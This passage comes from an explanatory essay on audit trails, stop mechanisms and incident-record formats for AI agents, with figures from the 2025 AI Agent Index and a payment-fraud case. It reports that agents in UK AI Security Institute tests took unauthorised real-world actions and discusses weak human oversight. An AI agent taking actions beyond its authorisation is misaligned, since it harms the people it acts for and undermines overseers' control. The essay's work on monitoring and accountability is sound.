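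Driouich and colleagues built the list into software that reads a firm's answers to a compliance questionnaire. Fixed rules catch the clear cases, such as a stated retention period of three months, and a language model handles ambiguous answers. They tested the software on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had marked 37 gaps, including gaps in accuracy and robustness. The reported rates imply that the software found 32 of the gaps and raised eight false alarms. GPT-4o, given the same list and a few examples, found 24 and raised 29 false alarms.

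That is a clear improvement, but the test was small and covered little of logging and oversight. The paper's table of test cases shows only two of the five logging gaps, and the paper is inconsistent about whether any system had the override gap. Above all, the software assesses what a firm writes about its logs without checking the logs themselves. If the invoice firm wrote that it records every payment, the software could not find the one the firm missed. Driouich and colleagues warn of false assurance and want experts to review the output.

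### What a pass leaves open

The payment of 6 October would do well in most of this audit, even though the money went to a fraudster. The record is complete, its hash verifies, the bank's log matches, and a person with enough authority approved the payment. Wang and colleagues point out that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Solozobov distinguishes documents that satisfy a requirement from evidence that lets an outsider judge whether the decision process was adequate to the risk. The screen copy in the firm's record is such evidence.

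A signature on an approval proves that someone used the approver's key, but not that the approver thought about the payment. Besides fatigue, *Let the Agent Do It?* names habit and the need to keep work moving as possible reasons for repeated approval. Hsu and colleagues therefore count a claim about human oversight as disproved if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance.

An auditor can look for careless approval in the pattern of answers. Suppose an approver answered 2,600 requests in six months and refused none. If one request in 100 was bad, she approved about 26 bad payments. If only one in 10,000 was bad, she probably never saw one, and the same record is compatible with careful work. Her answers to bad payments planted as tests help to distinguish the two cases. Refusal rates should not become a target, because an approver who knows that the auditor wants refusals can easily supply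 some.

A passing result also goes out of date quickly. Hsu and colleagues give each claim an expiry date and list the changes that void it sooner, such as a new model or broader credentials. Without such a list, a buyer can infer little from a certificate about the agent it will be using months later.

### What agent products disclose

Independent evidence on current practice is scarce. The best source is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025.

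| What the researchers found in public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented stop | 4 |
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
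| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

A documented stop may still be crude. Some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents or withdraw the deployment, but not stop a single run. At the invoice firm, holding one bad invoice would mean also halting 399 good ones.

The figures describe what companies disclose, which may differ from what their products can do. Staufer and colleagues ran no experiments, so they don't know whether the 20 documented stops work, and a product without a publicly documented stop may have an excellent one. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents. The index leaves out specialised and in-house agents, so it would not cover the invoice agent. Suppliers have also had most of a year to change their products since.

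Surveys by companies that sell AI services or advice need more caution. The index cites a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. The figure also measures interest in agents, not whether anyone keeps usable records of them.

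### Adopting a draft format now, or waiting

A firm that wants to do better than this can either build on one of the draft formats or wait for a finished standard.

The first reason to adopt standard records is that incident reports can be inconsistent. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that one company may call an event a safety anomaly while another calls a similar event a cyber incident. Companies may also count incidents differently. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, agents took 19 unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, which could be counted as 10 incidents or 19.

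A shared format would also help suppliers exchange records, and it would make audits cheaper. Suppose an auditor needs three days to learn a format and two to check each firm's records. Auditing forty firms would take 200 days if each used its own format, but only 83 if they all used the same one. Hsu and colleagues also argue that regulators will probably respond crudely if a serious accident forces them to act before a common framework exists.

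Software may soon translate between record formats, which some may see as a reason to delay a standard, but it can't recover a field that nobody recorded. In *EAIR* (2026), one AI auditor read 100 traces from seven agent frameworks without needing a common format, and reported at least one finding for every framework. Every finding cited a passage that existed in the trace, but that doesn't show that the findings were correct or that the auditor caught everything.

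The case for waiting is otherwise strong. Solozobov counted more than 25 existing formats and then added another. Sharif, Sato, B and Solozobov were each the only named author of their work, and any of them could lose interest. Agents also change fast, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

The greater danger is standardizing the wrong fields, because suppliers will build only what the list requires. None of the four lists compared earlier has a field for whether an action can be undone. There is also little evidence about which fields auditors need. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves to future research the study of how auditors and regulators use such records.

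Supporters of adopting can reply that a badly named field is much easier to fix than missing data. A program can rename the field in an afternoon, but last month's bank details are gone if nobody saved them. People also discover that a field is wrong by using it. Speed isn't much of a reason to hold off either, since Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action and writing a tamper-evident record before the action runs.

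This reply seems right about recording but much weaker about formats. The firm has good reason to start recording the facts today, but it can do so without committing to any one draft. Cost remains a fair objection for small firms, and the Eurasia Review article suggests common templates and shared testing facilities to reduce it.

### A small core with extensions

One compromise is to agree on a few core fields that hardly depend on the type of agent, and let each sector add its own. The core could be the fields that the invoice firm records for every decision, plus the format version. The account's age and the call to the old number would go in an extension for payments, and a hospital would have an extension for doses. Solozobov's schema has a required core and allows named extensions, but its core contains too little for this purpose. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language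 Models* similarly proposes "audit profiles" that set the minimum evidence for each sector.

For incidents, the Eurasia Review article offers a plausible core:

- the agent's assignment and tools;
- what it did or tried to do beyond the assignment;
- the evidence for classifying the event;
- how people detected and contained it;
- its effects on others;
- the conditions for resuming work.

The article also wants reports to separate what the agent did from researchers' guesses about what it intended.

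The core stays useful only if its fields keep their meaning. Its maintainers can add fields but should never reuse an old name for something new. Software should keep any extension it cannot interpret. A buyer can put these rules in a contract and require the supplier to export every record with a description of each field. Before signing, the buyer should ask for ten exported records and give them to someone who has never seen the product. If that person cannot work out who allowed each action, the core is too small or the supplier has filled it in badly.

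Two suppliers could also implement the core perfectly but use extensions to keep everything an investigator wants in private fields that nobody else can read. One remedy is to move a field into the core once several unrelated organisations have recorded it for a while and found that they mean the same thing by it. A field recording whether anyone can undo an action would be a good first candidate.
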